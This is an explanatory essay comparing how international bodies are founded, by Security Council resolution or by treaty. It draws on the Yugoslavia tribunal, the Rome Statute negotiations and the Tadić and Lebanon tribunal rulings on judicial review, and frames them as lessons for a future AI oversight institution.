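# Founding an international oversight body by Security Council resolution or by treaty: the Yugoslavia tribunal, the Tadić ruling, the International Criminal Court and lessons for AI

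## The two courts and the law behind each

An international oversight body needs a founding legal act, which can take two forms. The UN Security Council, the 15-member organ responsible for peace and security, can create the body by resolution, or states can negotiate a treaty that founds it and binds the states that join. Both methods produced international criminal courts in the 1990s. In May 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) by Resolution 827, and in July 1998 a diplomatic conference adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC).

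Anyone who wants to found an AI oversight body, meaning an institution that would inspect, verify or restrict the development of advanced AI, faces the same choice between a Security Council resolution and a treaty. The legal basis determines which states must cooperate with the body, and it affects how soon work can start, who pays for it and who can shut it down.

### What the Charter allows the Council to do

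The Council's power to create a court comes from several articles of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945. The legal case for the ICTY depends on reading these articles together, because no article mentions international criminal tribunals.

The Council's general mandate comes from Article 24, in which UN members give it "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, which limits this broad mandate.

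The Security Council imposes binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Articles 39 to 51). Article 39 requires it first to find that a situation amounts to aggression, a breach of the peace or at least a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define these terms and leaves the finding to the Council. The United Nations' 1993 *Report of the Secretary-General* recounts that the Council made this finding for Yugoslavia in resolution 808 of 22 February 1993, after reports of mass killings and "ethnic cleansing".

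Once it has made the finding, the Council can choose between two kinds of measure. Article 41 covers everything short of armed force. Its examples are cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. The list does not mention a court, but it opens with the words "may include", and the lawyers in the Tadić case later argued over what else those words allow. Article 42 covers military action by air, sea or land when the Council considers the Article 41 measures inadequate. The ICTY had no troops or police of its own and did not depend on Article 42.

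Article 29 allows the Council to set up subsidiary organs, bodies that help it perform its functions. The article alone puts no duties on states, and even a committee of diplomats can be a subsidiary organ. In the 1993 United Nations report, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali therefore proposed a tribunal that would be an enforcement measure under Chapter VII and, in form, a subsidiary organ, "but one of a judicial nature". He added that the Council would have no control over the tribunal's judicial work, which was unusual for a subsidiary organ.

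Article 25 obliges UN members "to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council assign the work to all members or only to some. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. This provision matters for any body that acts inside a country, because criminal prosecution and the regulation of an industry are ordinarily domestic matters.

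A Council-created body therefore has some basis in consent, because every UN member consented to Article 25 when it joined. But a member does not get to decide separately on the particular body, and it cannot escape its duty under Article 25 by declining to sign anything.

### The veto

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can defeat such a proposal by voting against it. In September 2025 the United States blocked a draft resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza put forward by all ten elected members, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025).

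The Council treats a permanent member's abstention as compatible with "concurring votes", though read literally the phrase might seem to require all five to vote in favour. As the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to veto it can abstain, and the resolution passes if it has nine votes. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining, a rare event whose previous instance *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* dates to 1973. More recently, a US draft endorsing an international stabilization force for Gaza passed with thirteen votes while China and Russia abstained, according to China Daily's *UN adopts Gaza resolution, China abstains citing need for for greater clarity*.

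A tribunal that can demand arrests from states needs Chapter VII as well as Article 29, and the veto applies to Chapter VII decisions. Article 29 alone might seem to avoid the veto, because it appears in the Charter under the heading "Procedure" and purely procedural decisions need only nine votes. The founder of a Council-created body therefore needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members, though they may abstain.

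### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty becomes binding on a state in stages, and the state can decline to go further at most of them. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules, and it also covers treaties that found international organizations.

Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty, but for a major treaty the signature is usually "subject to ratification", which means the state has not yet agreed to be bound. It must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 and told the UN in May 2002 that it did not intend to become a party.

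Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound by a treaty. Between signature and ratification, a government has time to obtain approval at home and pass any laws it needs, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes. A state that did not sign can become a state party later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

The treaty must also enter into force, which makes it binding between the states that have consented to it. Most treaties set their own condition for this. If a treaty sets none, all the negotiating states must consent first, which would give each of them something close to a veto. Large treaties therefore usually require a set number of ratifications, and some also require particular kinds of state to be among them, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Entry into force can take years. States concluded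 the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. The Rome Statute needed 60 ratifications and entered into force on 1 July 2002, almost four years after its adoption.

From then on each party must perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party) "without its consent", and Article 35 requires that a third state accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A rule in a treaty can still bind a state that never joined if the rule is also customary international law, the law that arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. The ban on genocide is one such rule. It is much harder to establish that custom requires a state to admit a particular organization's inspectors or hand suspects to a particular court.

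Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty also does not bind a state in relation to events that ended before the treaty took effect for that state. The Council faced no such rule in 1993 and gave the ICTY power over crimes committed since 1 January 1991, more than two years before the tribunal existed. To avoid punishing people under new law, Boutros-Ghali proposed in the United Nations report that the tribunal apply only rules that were already beyond doubt part of customary law.

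### The three courts and Duško Tadić

All three courts try individuals, not states. States come in as the authorities that must arrest suspects, supply evidence and enforce sentences.

The ICTY sat in The Hague. The Council created it unanimously on 25 May 1993 to prosecute four kinds of crime committed in the former Yugoslavia: grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions (the 1949 treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war), other violations of the laws of war, genocide and crimes against humanity. It indicted 161 people, from ordinary soldiers to heads of government and a sitting head of state, and closed on 31 December 2017.

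On 8 November 1994 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) in the same way, through resolution 955. Rwanda, then an elected member of the Council, voted against and China abstained, but neither could block the resolution. The ICTR sat in Arusha, Tanzania. It tried people for genocide and other serious crimes committed in Rwanda during 1994, and Rwandans for such crimes committed in neighbouring states. It closed at the end of 2015. The Residual Mechanism, a small body created by the Council, took over both tribunals' remaining work.

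The ICC is also based in The Hague, but it is not part of the UN. It has jurisdiction (the legal power to decide cases) over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, describes it as a court of last resort. In November 2026 it had 125 member states, including seven partway through the one-year process of leaving, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

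Duško Tadić was a local Bosnian Serb politician and the first person the ICTY tried. In May 1992 Serb forces attacked the town of Kozarac, killed some 800 of its roughly 4,000 inhabitants and drove out the non-Serb population. Tadić took part in the round-up and killed two Muslim policemen, according to the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet “Prijedor” (IT-94-1) Duško Tadić*. German police arrested him in Munich in February 1994, and Germany transferred him to The Hague on 24 April 1995. Before the trial his lawyers argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges rejected this argument on 2 October 1995, and the trial opened in May 1996. His final sentence, set in January 2000 after two rounds of appeals, was 20 years. He served his time in Germany, which released him early, in July 2008.

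### Primacy and complementarity

An international court needs a rule for cases that a national court could also try, and the ICTY and ICC have opposite ones.

The ICTY had primacy over national courts. They could try the same crimes, but the tribunal could ask them to give up a case at any stage, and states had to comply. In Tadić's case, German authorities were already pursuing him for his conduct in the Prijedor region of Bosnia when the ICTY stepped in. The tribunal's first hearing, on 8 November 1994, concerned a request that Germany defer to it. Germany did so, and Tadić was in The Hague five and a half months after the hearing. The tribunal did not need to show that the German courts were failing to do their job, and nobody had accused them of that. The tribunal could also send cases to national courts, and in its later years it sent 13 accused to courts in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia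 and Serbia.

Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC may take a case only where the national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. In 2011 the Security Council asked the ICC prosecutor to look into the situation in Libya, a request known as a referral, and the court issued warrants for Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. Libya wanted to try both men itself. In May 2013 ICC judges refused its request for Saif al-Islam. A militia in the town of Zintan was holding him, the government could not get him into its own custody, and the judges concluded that Libya was unable to carry out a genuine prosecution. In October they left al-Senussi to the Libyan courts because they found the proceedings against him there genuine.

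The way a court is founded influences whether it takes priority over national courts, but doesn't determine it. States that can choose whether to join a court have good reason to insist that their own courts go first. They could still write primacy into a treaty, however, and the Security Council could create a body that defers to national regulators.

### The ICTY and the ICC compared

| | ICTY | ICC |
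|---|---|---|
| **Founding act** | Security Council resolution 827, 25 May 1993 | Rome Statute, adopted 17 July 1998, in force 1 July 2002 |
| **Who is bound** | All UN members | States parties; others only if they consent or the Council obliges them |
| **Territory** | The former Yugoslavia | Territory of states parties, and their nationals' crimes anywhere; any state after a Council referral |
| **Time limit** | Crimes since 1 January 1991, with the end date left to the Council | Crimes since 1 July 2002 or, as a rule, since the state joined, if later |
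| **Funding** | Mainly assessed contributions (legally obligatory shares of the budget) from all UN members | Mainly assessed contributions from states parties |
| **How it ends** | By Council decision; closed 31 December 2017 | No end date; individual states can leave on one year's notice |

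## Why the Council acted in 1993 and states chose a treaty in 1998

In resolution 808 of 22 February 1993, the Security Council decided that there would be an international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but it did not say how to create one or on what legal basis. It asked Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali for proposals, within 60 days if possible. In his 1993 report (United Nations document S/25704), he compared a treaty with a Council decision and explained why he preferred a Council decision.

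The Council had already tried milder measures. During 1992 it reminded the warring parties that anyone who committed or ordered grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions was individually responsible, demanded under Chapter VII that the violations stop, and asked for a commission of experts to examine the evidence. Reports of mass killings kept arriving. By the time Boutros-Ghali wrote, 29 member states, including Yugoslavia, had offered him suggestions or comments.

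### The choice in 1993

Boutros-Ghali first considered a treaty, which he said was how a tribunal would be founded "in the normal course of events". A treaty would let drafters work through every issue in detail and let each sovereign state decide whether to join.

As many of the comments had pointed out, the drawback of a treaty was the time states would need to negotiate the text and collect enough ratifications to bring it into force. Even then, there was "no guarantee" that the states the tribunal most needed would ratify. Those were the states where the crimes had happened and where most suspects and witnesses lived. Their governments had little reason to ratify, since some of their officials were likely defendants.

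Several suggestions would have given the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, a part in drafting or reviewing the tribunal's statute. Boutros-Ghali rejected this because it would take too long, given the urgency the Council had expressed in resolution 808. His decision left the founding text to the Secretary-General's staff and a Council of fifteen states, though the Assembly kept its role in the tribunal's budget and administration.

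He therefore recommended a Council decision under Chapter VII, which would take effect immediately and bind every state to carry it out. He cited as a precedent resolution 687 of 1991 on Iraq and Kuwait, which had led the Council to set up subsidiary organs under Chapter VII. Those bodies inspected weapons and handled compensation claims but tried no one, so the precedent was only partial. Tadić's lawyers later asked the tribunal itself to decide whether the Charter let the Council go as far as creating a criminal court.

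On 25 May, three months after resolution 808, *Security Council resolution 827* (1993) approved the Secretary-General's report and adopted the tribunal's statute, which was annexed to it. The resolution required all states to cooperate fully with the tribunal and to take any steps necessary under their domestic law. Governments took on these duties without a ratification vote in any parliament.

The tribunal existed in law from that day, but it had no judges, no prosecutor and no agreement with the Netherlands about its seat. Its first hearing took place in November 1994, almost eighteen months later. Founding a body by resolution avoids years of negotiation and ratification, but the founder still has to recruit staff and find premises.

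### Three limits on the tribunal

Boutros-Ghali attached three limits to his proposal, and they narrowed the power that the Council was claiming.

Because the tribunal was an enforcement measure, Boutros-Ghali tied its life span to the restoration and maintenance of peace in the former Yugoslavia and to the Council's decisions on that subject. The Council followed him in resolution 827, where it described the tribunal as an "ad hoc measure" with a "sole purpose" and left itself to set the date when the tribunal's jurisdiction would end, "upon the restoration of peace". Boutros-Ghali also made clear that the decision did not create a permanent criminal court, which the General Assembly and its legal experts were considering separately.

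**Independence.** The rule that the Council could not direct the judges protected the tribunal's judgments, but it did not guarantee that the tribunal would continue to exist. The International Law Commission explained in its *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994) that a UN organ cannot reject or amend the decisions of a court it creates, but the court still depends on that organ for its existence.

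The tribunal would apply only customary law, so the Council would not "legislate". Boutros-Ghali listed the treaties whose rules had become customary law: the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the Hague Convention on land warfare of 1907, the Genocide Convention of 1948 and the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal of 1945. The Council could limit the tribunal to existing law only because states had spent decades writing the rules. In a field without settled rules, somebody would have to make them before a similar body could enforce them.

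### Why a permanent court needed a treaty

The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that prepares draft treaties for the General Assembly. In July 1994, fourteen months after resolution 827, it adopted a draft statute of 60 articles for a permanent criminal court and recommended that the Assembly call a conference to turn the draft into a treaty.

Its members had disagreed about how to create the court. Several wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to do it by resolution, without a treaty. They argued that the states where terrible crimes occur are often the least likely to join a treaty, so the court could be left with only "virtuous" states whose own conduct would never require it. Boutros-Ghali had essentially the same worry about ratification. Other members wanted to amend the UN Charter to make the court a principal organ of the UN, but the UN had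 never added one, and the majority preferred a treaty.

The Commission rejected a resolution for several reasons. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to do anything outside the running of the UN. A court needs states to hand over accused people, and the Commission thought that only a treaty could impose that duty. A treaty that a state accepts through its constitutional procedures also normally has the force of law inside that state, and a government may need that legal force before it can arrest anyone. A UN organ can also easily amend or revoke its own resolutions, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent court.

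The argument about handing over suspects seems to conflict with what the Council did in 1993, when it required all states to hand them over. Delegates addressed this in late 1994, when the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, debated the draft. According to the United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (1995), some of them pointed out that a Council resolution does bind states, "but only in relation to a particular situation covered by Chapter VII".

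The Council must find a threat to the peace before it can found a court, a condition that a permanent court does not fit. In 1993 the Council could cite a particular war, but a permanent court has to be ready for crimes that nobody has yet committed, in countries that may be at peace when it opens. To found one by resolution, the Council would have had to treat the possibility of atrocities anywhere as a standing threat, or pass a new resolution for each conflict. The life-span limit was also a problem, since a permanent court has no closing date.

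Most delegations in the Sixth Committee favoured a treaty, for political as well as legal reasons. Criminal jurisdiction is close to the core of state sovereignty, and they expected a court to have more authority if states had expressly agreed to it. Supporters of a Charter amendment replied that a treaty could not guarantee wide membership. One delegate who accepted a treaty worried about the delay before it entered into force, and proposed applying the statute provisionally if the Council requested it in a situation that threatened the peace.

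### Selective justice and control by the Council

Some delegates objected to Council-created courts on principle. The Council, a political body, was choosing which conflicts deserved a tribunal, and the Charter does not require it to treat similar conflicts alike. Any permanent member could also veto a tribunal that would try its own forces or those of an ally.

*Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* (Scharf, 1998) illustrates this selectivity with atrocities in Cambodia, East Timor, Uganda, Iraq and elsewhere that had led to no international trials, and blames the Cold War. Scharf was a law professor who had worked on the proposed court at the US State Department. After the massacres in Rwanda in 1994, the country's prime minister-designate asked the Council whether it had failed to set up a similar court "because we're Africans". The Council did create the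 Rwanda tribunal that November. Then, by Scharf's account, "tribunal fatigue" set in. The Council's members had to agree a statute, choose judges and a prosecutor, negotiate with host states and find money for each tribunal, and they were unwilling to keep repeating the work. The speed of a resolution was therefore much less of an advantage for a series of emergencies than it had been for a single one.

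A permanent court would remove the need to choose conflicts one at a time, but the Council might still control it. Under the 1994 draft, the Council could refer a situation to the court even if the states concerned had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. Article 23(3) also barred any prosecution arising from a situation that the Council was handling under Chapter VII, unless the Council permitted it, and any permanent member could veto that permission. The Commission denied that this was simply a veto over prosecutions, since the bar applied only while the Council was actually taking action. But Chapter VII action can last for years, and the most serious crimes tend to occur in the situations that prompt it.

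Several Commission members opposed the bar because it let political decisions stop a court. Others warned that the Council's powers would create a substantial inequality between the permanent members and other states, and would discourage states from joining. In the Sixth Committee, one delegate wanted no relationship between the court and the UN. Another thought it paradoxical that the draft took its crimes largely from the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, as if the Council were "almost the supreme source of international law". That delegate evidently did not accept that the Council had avoided making law by applying existing law.

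Some delegates supported the Security Council's power of referral because they thought a court's jurisdiction could not depend entirely on consent. Referral also addressed the problem that only "virtuous" states might join, because it gave the court a way to reach those that refused. The Commission presented it as an alternative to creating more ad hoc tribunals.

### What negotiators gave up at Rome

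Delegations from 160 countries negotiated in Rome for five weeks in the summer of 1998. According to Scharf, the United States wanted a court under the Council's control because it sent forces abroad more than any other country and feared that an independent prosecutor would single them out. Most other governments thought no country's citizens should be exempt.

The conference kept the Council's power to refer situations to the court but removed its power to block prosecutions by withholding permission. Under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the Council can postpone an investigation or case for twelve months and renew the postponement, but only by passing a resolution. This reversed the effect of the veto. Under the 1994 draft, one permanent member could have kept the court out of a situation by vetoing permission to prosecute, whereas under Article 16 it can keep a case going by vetoing the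 postponement.

India wanted to remove both powers. Its delegate argued that the Council was gaining "the power to block and the power to bind" states that had not joined, and that the Charter had never authorised the Council to set up criminal courts. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) records that Norway moved that the conference take no action on India's amendments. The motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions.

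Supporters of a strong court had to give up universal jurisdiction, the power to try the worst crimes wherever they occurred and whatever the suspect's nationality. They argued, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1995), that every state already had the right to prosecute such crimes itself, so states could give the same right to a fair international court. The 1994 draft statute gave the court much narrower jurisdiction. Except for genocide, a state that joined would still have to declare which crimes it accepted, and a case could go ahead only if both the state holding the suspect and the state where the crime took place had accepted jurisdiction.

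The conference settled between these positions. Unless the Council refers a case, the court can hear it only if the state where the crime occurred or the suspect's own state has joined or consented. China's delegate said that his government could not accept the "universal jurisdiction" given to the court, while the chief US negotiator, David Scheffer, told the Senate that his delegation had defeated universal jurisdiction. Scheffer's description fits the text better, because the treaty still requires a link to a consenting state. The compromise left a considerable gap. If a leader commits atrocities at home in a state that has not joined, and then travels to one that has, the court cannot try that leader unless the home state consents or the Council refers the case.

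The compromise also allowed the court to try citizens of states that had not joined, if the crime took place in a state that had. The United States saw this as imposing the treaty on states that had not joined it. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch answered that the statute placed no new duties on those states, and that the United States itself prosecuted foreigners under anti-terrorism treaties without asking their governments. Dicker's distinction between binding a state and trying its citizens is sound, but it may not reassure a government whose officers could face trial.

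The United States tried to change the rule up to the last day. Scheffer confirmed to the Senate that it had warned several countries it might withdraw US forces from their territory. The conference voted 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions, to take no action on the US amendment, and delegates applauded at length, according to The Irish Times' *War crimes court vote goes against Washington*. Other concessions to reluctant governments included a right for states to opt out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. The prosecutor can open investigations without a request from a state or the Council, a power the Commission had refused in 1994, but only with the approval of three judges. The conference postponed defining aggression and left out terrorism, drug trafficking and any ban on nuclear weapons.

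The treaty method was supposed to give states time to examine every issue, and they had spent four years on the draft. Yet Singapore's delegate complained that a small group of countries had drafted the jurisdiction rules in the final hours, and Uruguay's delegate said many issues had not been given enough time.

### The vote and the sixty ratifications

On 17 July 1998 the conference adopted the Rome Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States had asked for an unrecorded vote, so there is no official record of how each state voted. The United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against it. Scharf named the other four as Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen.

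China voted against the treaty because it wanted jurisdiction to depend on state consent, objected to the prosecutor's independent powers and thought the conference should have proceeded by consensus. Israel voted against it over a provision that made transferring population into occupied territory a war crime. Britain, France and Russia found the safeguards sufficient and voted in favour.

Two of the five permanent members of the Security Council therefore opposed the court at its founding. Either could have vetoed it in the Council, but at Rome they could only decline to join.

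Negotiators still had to decide how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force. In the 1995 committee, delegates who wanted broad acceptance had suggested about 60, while others feared delay and proposed no more than 20 or 25. The conference chose 60. Scharf told the US Senate in July 1998 that the court would exist within five years with or without American support, since nearly twice the required number of states strongly favoured it. The statute entered into force on 1 July 2002, eight years after the Commission finished its draft. The court began without some of the most powerful states as members, as Boutros-Ghali had feared would happen to a tribunal founded by treaty.

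### Questions for a founder

The reasoning of 1993 can be turned into questions about any proposed body:

- Is there a particular situation that the Council has found, or would find, to be a threat to the peace?
- Would the states that the body most needs to reach refuse to ratify a treaty, or ratify too late?
- Do the rules it would enforce already exist and bind those states?
- Could the body close once the threat has passed?

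If the answers are yes, a resolution is the better choice, provided that it can pass the Council. The drafters of the permanent court had other concerns:

- Must the body deal with situations that nobody can yet identify?
- Must it survive if the governments that created it change their minds?
- Will states have to change their own laws, and will their parliaments do so without having ratified anything?
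- Can it do useful work while some powerful states stay outside?

Answering yes to these questions favours a treaty. A founder may well answer yes to questions on both lists, especially when a body must be permanent and also reach states that will not join. The drafters of the Rome Statute faced both needs, so they founded the court by treaty and let the Council refer situations to it.

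## The Tadić appeal: can a Council-created court judge its own legality?

On 23 June 1995, Duško Tadić's lawyers asked the ICTY to dismiss all the charges against him, arguing that the Security Council had no power to create the court. They also objected to its primacy over national courts and to its jurisdiction over the crimes in the indictment. If the judges accepted the argument about the Council's power, they would have to let Tadić go, and every other defendant could ask for the same.

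The judges first had to decide whether they were allowed to consider that argument. The trial judges ruled on 10 August that they were not, and the appeals judges reversed that ruling on 2 October.

### The trial judges' refusal

In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), three trial judges took jurisdiction to mean the limits on the cases they could hear, based on the time, place and nature of an offence. In their view, whether the Council had lawfully created the tribunal was a question about the Council's powers, and the tribunal was "not a constitutional court set up to scrutinise" the acts of UN organs.

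The tribunal's statute gave it one task, prosecuting serious violations of humanitarian law in the former Yugoslavia. The Council had taken care to guarantee fair trials, but the trial judges did not think this meant it wanted them to review the resolution that created the tribunal. They also relied on the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which had noted in 1962 that the UN has no procedure for determining whether its organs' acts are valid. Finally, they thought a court should not decide whether Yugoslavia was an emergency that justified a tribunal, because that was a political question.

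Although the judges said they had no authority to rule on the Council's conduct, they discussed it at length. A criminal court needs people to see it as legitimate, so they thought it would be inappropriate to dismiss Tadić's argument "without comment". They accepted that the Council would exceed its powers if it acted arbitrarily or for an ulterior purpose, and declared that it had "without doubt" not acted arbitrarily.

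### How the appeals judges reached the question

Tadić could appeal before his trial only if the trial judges had rejected an objection to jurisdiction. The prosecution argued in writing that his challenge to the tribunal's creation was not such an objection. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), the appeals judges replied that whether the tribunal had the right to try him was too fundamental a question to leave until the end of "a potentially lengthy, emotional and expensive trial".

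They then rejected the trial judges' idea of jurisdiction. The word comes from the Latin *jurisdictio*, the power to state the law, and they reasoned that this power must be legitimate. A court that was never validly created has no authority over any crime, place or period, so an objection to its creation is more fundamental than an objection to the limits of its authority. They allowed that a narrower meaning might suit a national legal system, in which one court can leave a question to another. International law does not divide work among courts in this way. Each tribunal is "a self-contained system", and there may be no other court to answer a question that it declines.

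The trial judges had asked what powers the Council meant to give the tribunal. The appeals judges thought this treated the tribunal as a mere subsidiary organ of the Council, "totally in its power and at its mercy". They reasoned that the Council had chosen to create a court, and that any court has some powers whether or not its founder lists them. They therefore distinguished the tribunal's primary jurisdiction, over the crimes named in its statute, from its incidental or inherent jurisdiction, which arises automatically from judicial work.

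A court's power to determine its own jurisdiction, which lawyers call *compétence de la compétence*, is a major part of that inherent jurisdiction. The appeals judges held that a founding text can restrict this power only in express words, and that even an express restriction is controversial if it might undermine a court's independence or judicial character. The ICTY's statute contained no restriction, so they concluded that they could examine Tadić's objection and had to do so.

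The appeals judges denied that reviewing the Council's resolution made them a constitutional court for the UN. They would examine it only to decide whether the tribunal could try Tadić. This is called incidental review, in which a court considers whether an act is valid because its decision in a particular case depends on it. The judges also conceded that the Council's wide discretion left them little to review. Their power would matter most if a resolution were in "manifest contradiction" with the Charter's purposes and principles.

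The appeal judges briefly dismissed the "political question" argument, calling the doctrine a remnant of very old arbitration treaties. The ICJ had said in 1962 that most interpretations of the Charter have political significance, but that interpreting a treaty is still judicial work.

The appeals judges upheld their power of review by four votes to one and unanimously rejected Tadić's claim that the Council had acted unlawfully. The headline of the ICTY's press release, *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995), omitted the split vote.

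### What the two ICJ opinions support

The trial and appeals judges both cited the ICJ's 1971 *Namibia* opinion. The Council had asked the ICJ what the legal consequences were for states of South Africa remaining in Namibia despite a Council resolution. The trial judges quoted the ICJ's statement that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN organs. The appeals judges quoted the passage that follows, in which the ICJ said it would consider the objections raised to the resolutions "in the course of its reasoning" before determining any legal consequences.

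Judge Sidhwa voted with the majority but gave his own reasons. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sidhwa on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal* (1995), he recounts that the ICJ went on to find the Council's decisions consistent with the Charter and binding. He also quotes several ICJ judges, including Judge Onyeama, who did not think a court could state the consequences of an act "without itself testing the lawfulness of the origin" of that act.

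The appeals judges' other main authority was the *Effect of Awards* opinion of 1954. The General Assembly had founded the UN Administrative Tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff, and some argued that a subsidiary organ's judgments could not bind the Assembly that created it. The ICJ replied that the answer depended on the Assembly's intention and the functions it had conferred, not on whether the tribunal was called a subsidiary organ, and that the Assembly had intended "to establish a judicial body". The Assembly's power to create such a tribunal was also disputed, so the ICJ examined that too.

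These opinions show that the trial judges misread the ICJ, and that a court with no general power to review UN organs can still examine an act on which its own answer depends. They give much less support to a court that examines its own foundation, because the ICJ was considering the acts of other bodies, not its own existence. The Charter created the ICJ as a principal organ of the UN, alongside the Council, whereas the ICTY was the Council's subsidiary. In 1954 the ICJ, not the Administrative Tribunal, examined whether that tribunal had a lawful foundation. The Administrative Tribunal's statute also expressly let it settle disputes over its own competence, while the ICTY's statute had no such provision.

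The appeals judges therefore had to rely on their argument about the nature of a court to take the final step, from reviewing another body's act to reviewing the act that created their own tribunal.

### Judge Li's objection

Judge Li (1995), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Li on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal*, agreed that Tadić's appeal should fail but thought his colleagues should not have reviewed the resolution that created the tribunal. He wrote that a tribunal's power to determine its jurisdiction lets it decide the limits of its own authority, but does not extend to the Council's decision to create it. The statute gave the tribunal the power to prosecute certain crimes, and neither the statute nor the Charter gave it the power to review resolutions. He therefore considered the review "ultra vires and unlawful", meaning that the judges had exceeded their powers by conducting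 it.

Li also thought judges were the wrong people for the task. He argued that whether a situation threatens peace, and what to do about it, are political questions that the Council is well qualified to answer. He described the tribunal's judges as "trained only in law" and "really ignorant" of international political affairs.

This second criticism misses much of what Tadić argued on appeal. He disputed whether the Charter allowed the Council to respond to the war by creating a criminal court, which is a question of treaty interpretation that legal training prepares judges to answer. He no longer disputed that the war threatened the peace, or that the Council could make that finding. Li's criticism would be stronger against a defendant who denied that any threat existed, and the majority chose not to explore the limits of the Council's discretion on that question.

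Li's argument about power is harder to answer, since the statute did not address the point. The majority's best reply is that nobody else could hear the objection. The ICJ decides disputes between states, so Tadić could not bring a case there. Sidhwa considered an accused person's chance of getting the Council to examine the matter "far too remote, if not non-existent". He also noted that American law prevents individuals from using a court case to challenge whether the court was lawfully established. That rule seems to favour Li, but it still allows the state to bring the challenge in direct proceedings. On Li's approach, the ICTY could have imprisoned Tadić without any court considering whether the tribunal was lawfully established.

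### The opposite answer in the Lebanon case

Seventeen years later, judges at another Council-created court agreed with Li. In 2007 the Council had created the Special Tribunal for Lebanon by resolution, after Lebanon did not ratify an agreement it had signed with the UN. Four men faced charges over the bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February 2005. Lawyers for three of them, including Salim Ayyash, appealed, arguing that the tribunal was illegal.

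In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals Against the Trial Chamber's Decision* (2012), five appeals judges unanimously dismissed the appeals. They held by four to one that they had no authority to review the Council's resolution. The appeals judges in Tadić had reached the opposite conclusion by the same margin.

The Tadić judges had assumed that a court keeps its inherent powers unless its founding text removes them. The Lebanon judges instead concluded that they had no power to review the Council, because neither their statute nor the Charter provided for it. When states drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected proposals to give this power even to the ICJ. The Lebanon tribunal, which stood outside the UN system, could hardly claim more authority than the ICJ.

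The Lebanon judges then argued that such review is not incidental. If a court finds its founding resolution invalid, all its cases end and the Council's decision has no effect. They thought such a finding would in effect be a binding order against the Council. In the ICJ cases, by contrast, UN organs had asked for non-binding advice.

This objection identifies a real weakness in Tadić. Incidental review is a modest power when a ruling affects one case and leaves the challenged act otherwise in force, but every ICTY prosecution depended on the same resolution. Judge David Baragwanath, the dissenter in the Lebanon case, answered that a court should not avoid a ruling because its effect would be drastic, since judicial review exists to keep powerful decision-makers within the law. He compared the accused to the defendant in an English case about a "no smoking" sign in a railway carriage. The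 House of Lords held that the criminal court had to consider the argument that the sign was unlawful, although nobody had expressly given that court the power to review such decisions.

The majority also argued that they had no standard to apply, because the Charter does not define a threat to the peace and the Council has no duty to explain its reasons. Any attempt to judge whether the Council had decided correctly would, they said, be "mere speculation". Baragwanath agreed that judges should be slow to interfere, but he thought this justified light review rather than none. In his view, a court should step in only if the Council had clearly exceeded its authority. He applied that test and upheld the resolution.

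The majority's position was weakest on whether a tribunal was a measure the Council could choose. The majority judges called that choice essentially political, but they also interpreted the Council's legal powers by reading the list of measures in Article 41 as open-ended. They criticised the trial judges for addressing the defence's arguments after holding that they could not review the resolution, but came close to doing the same.

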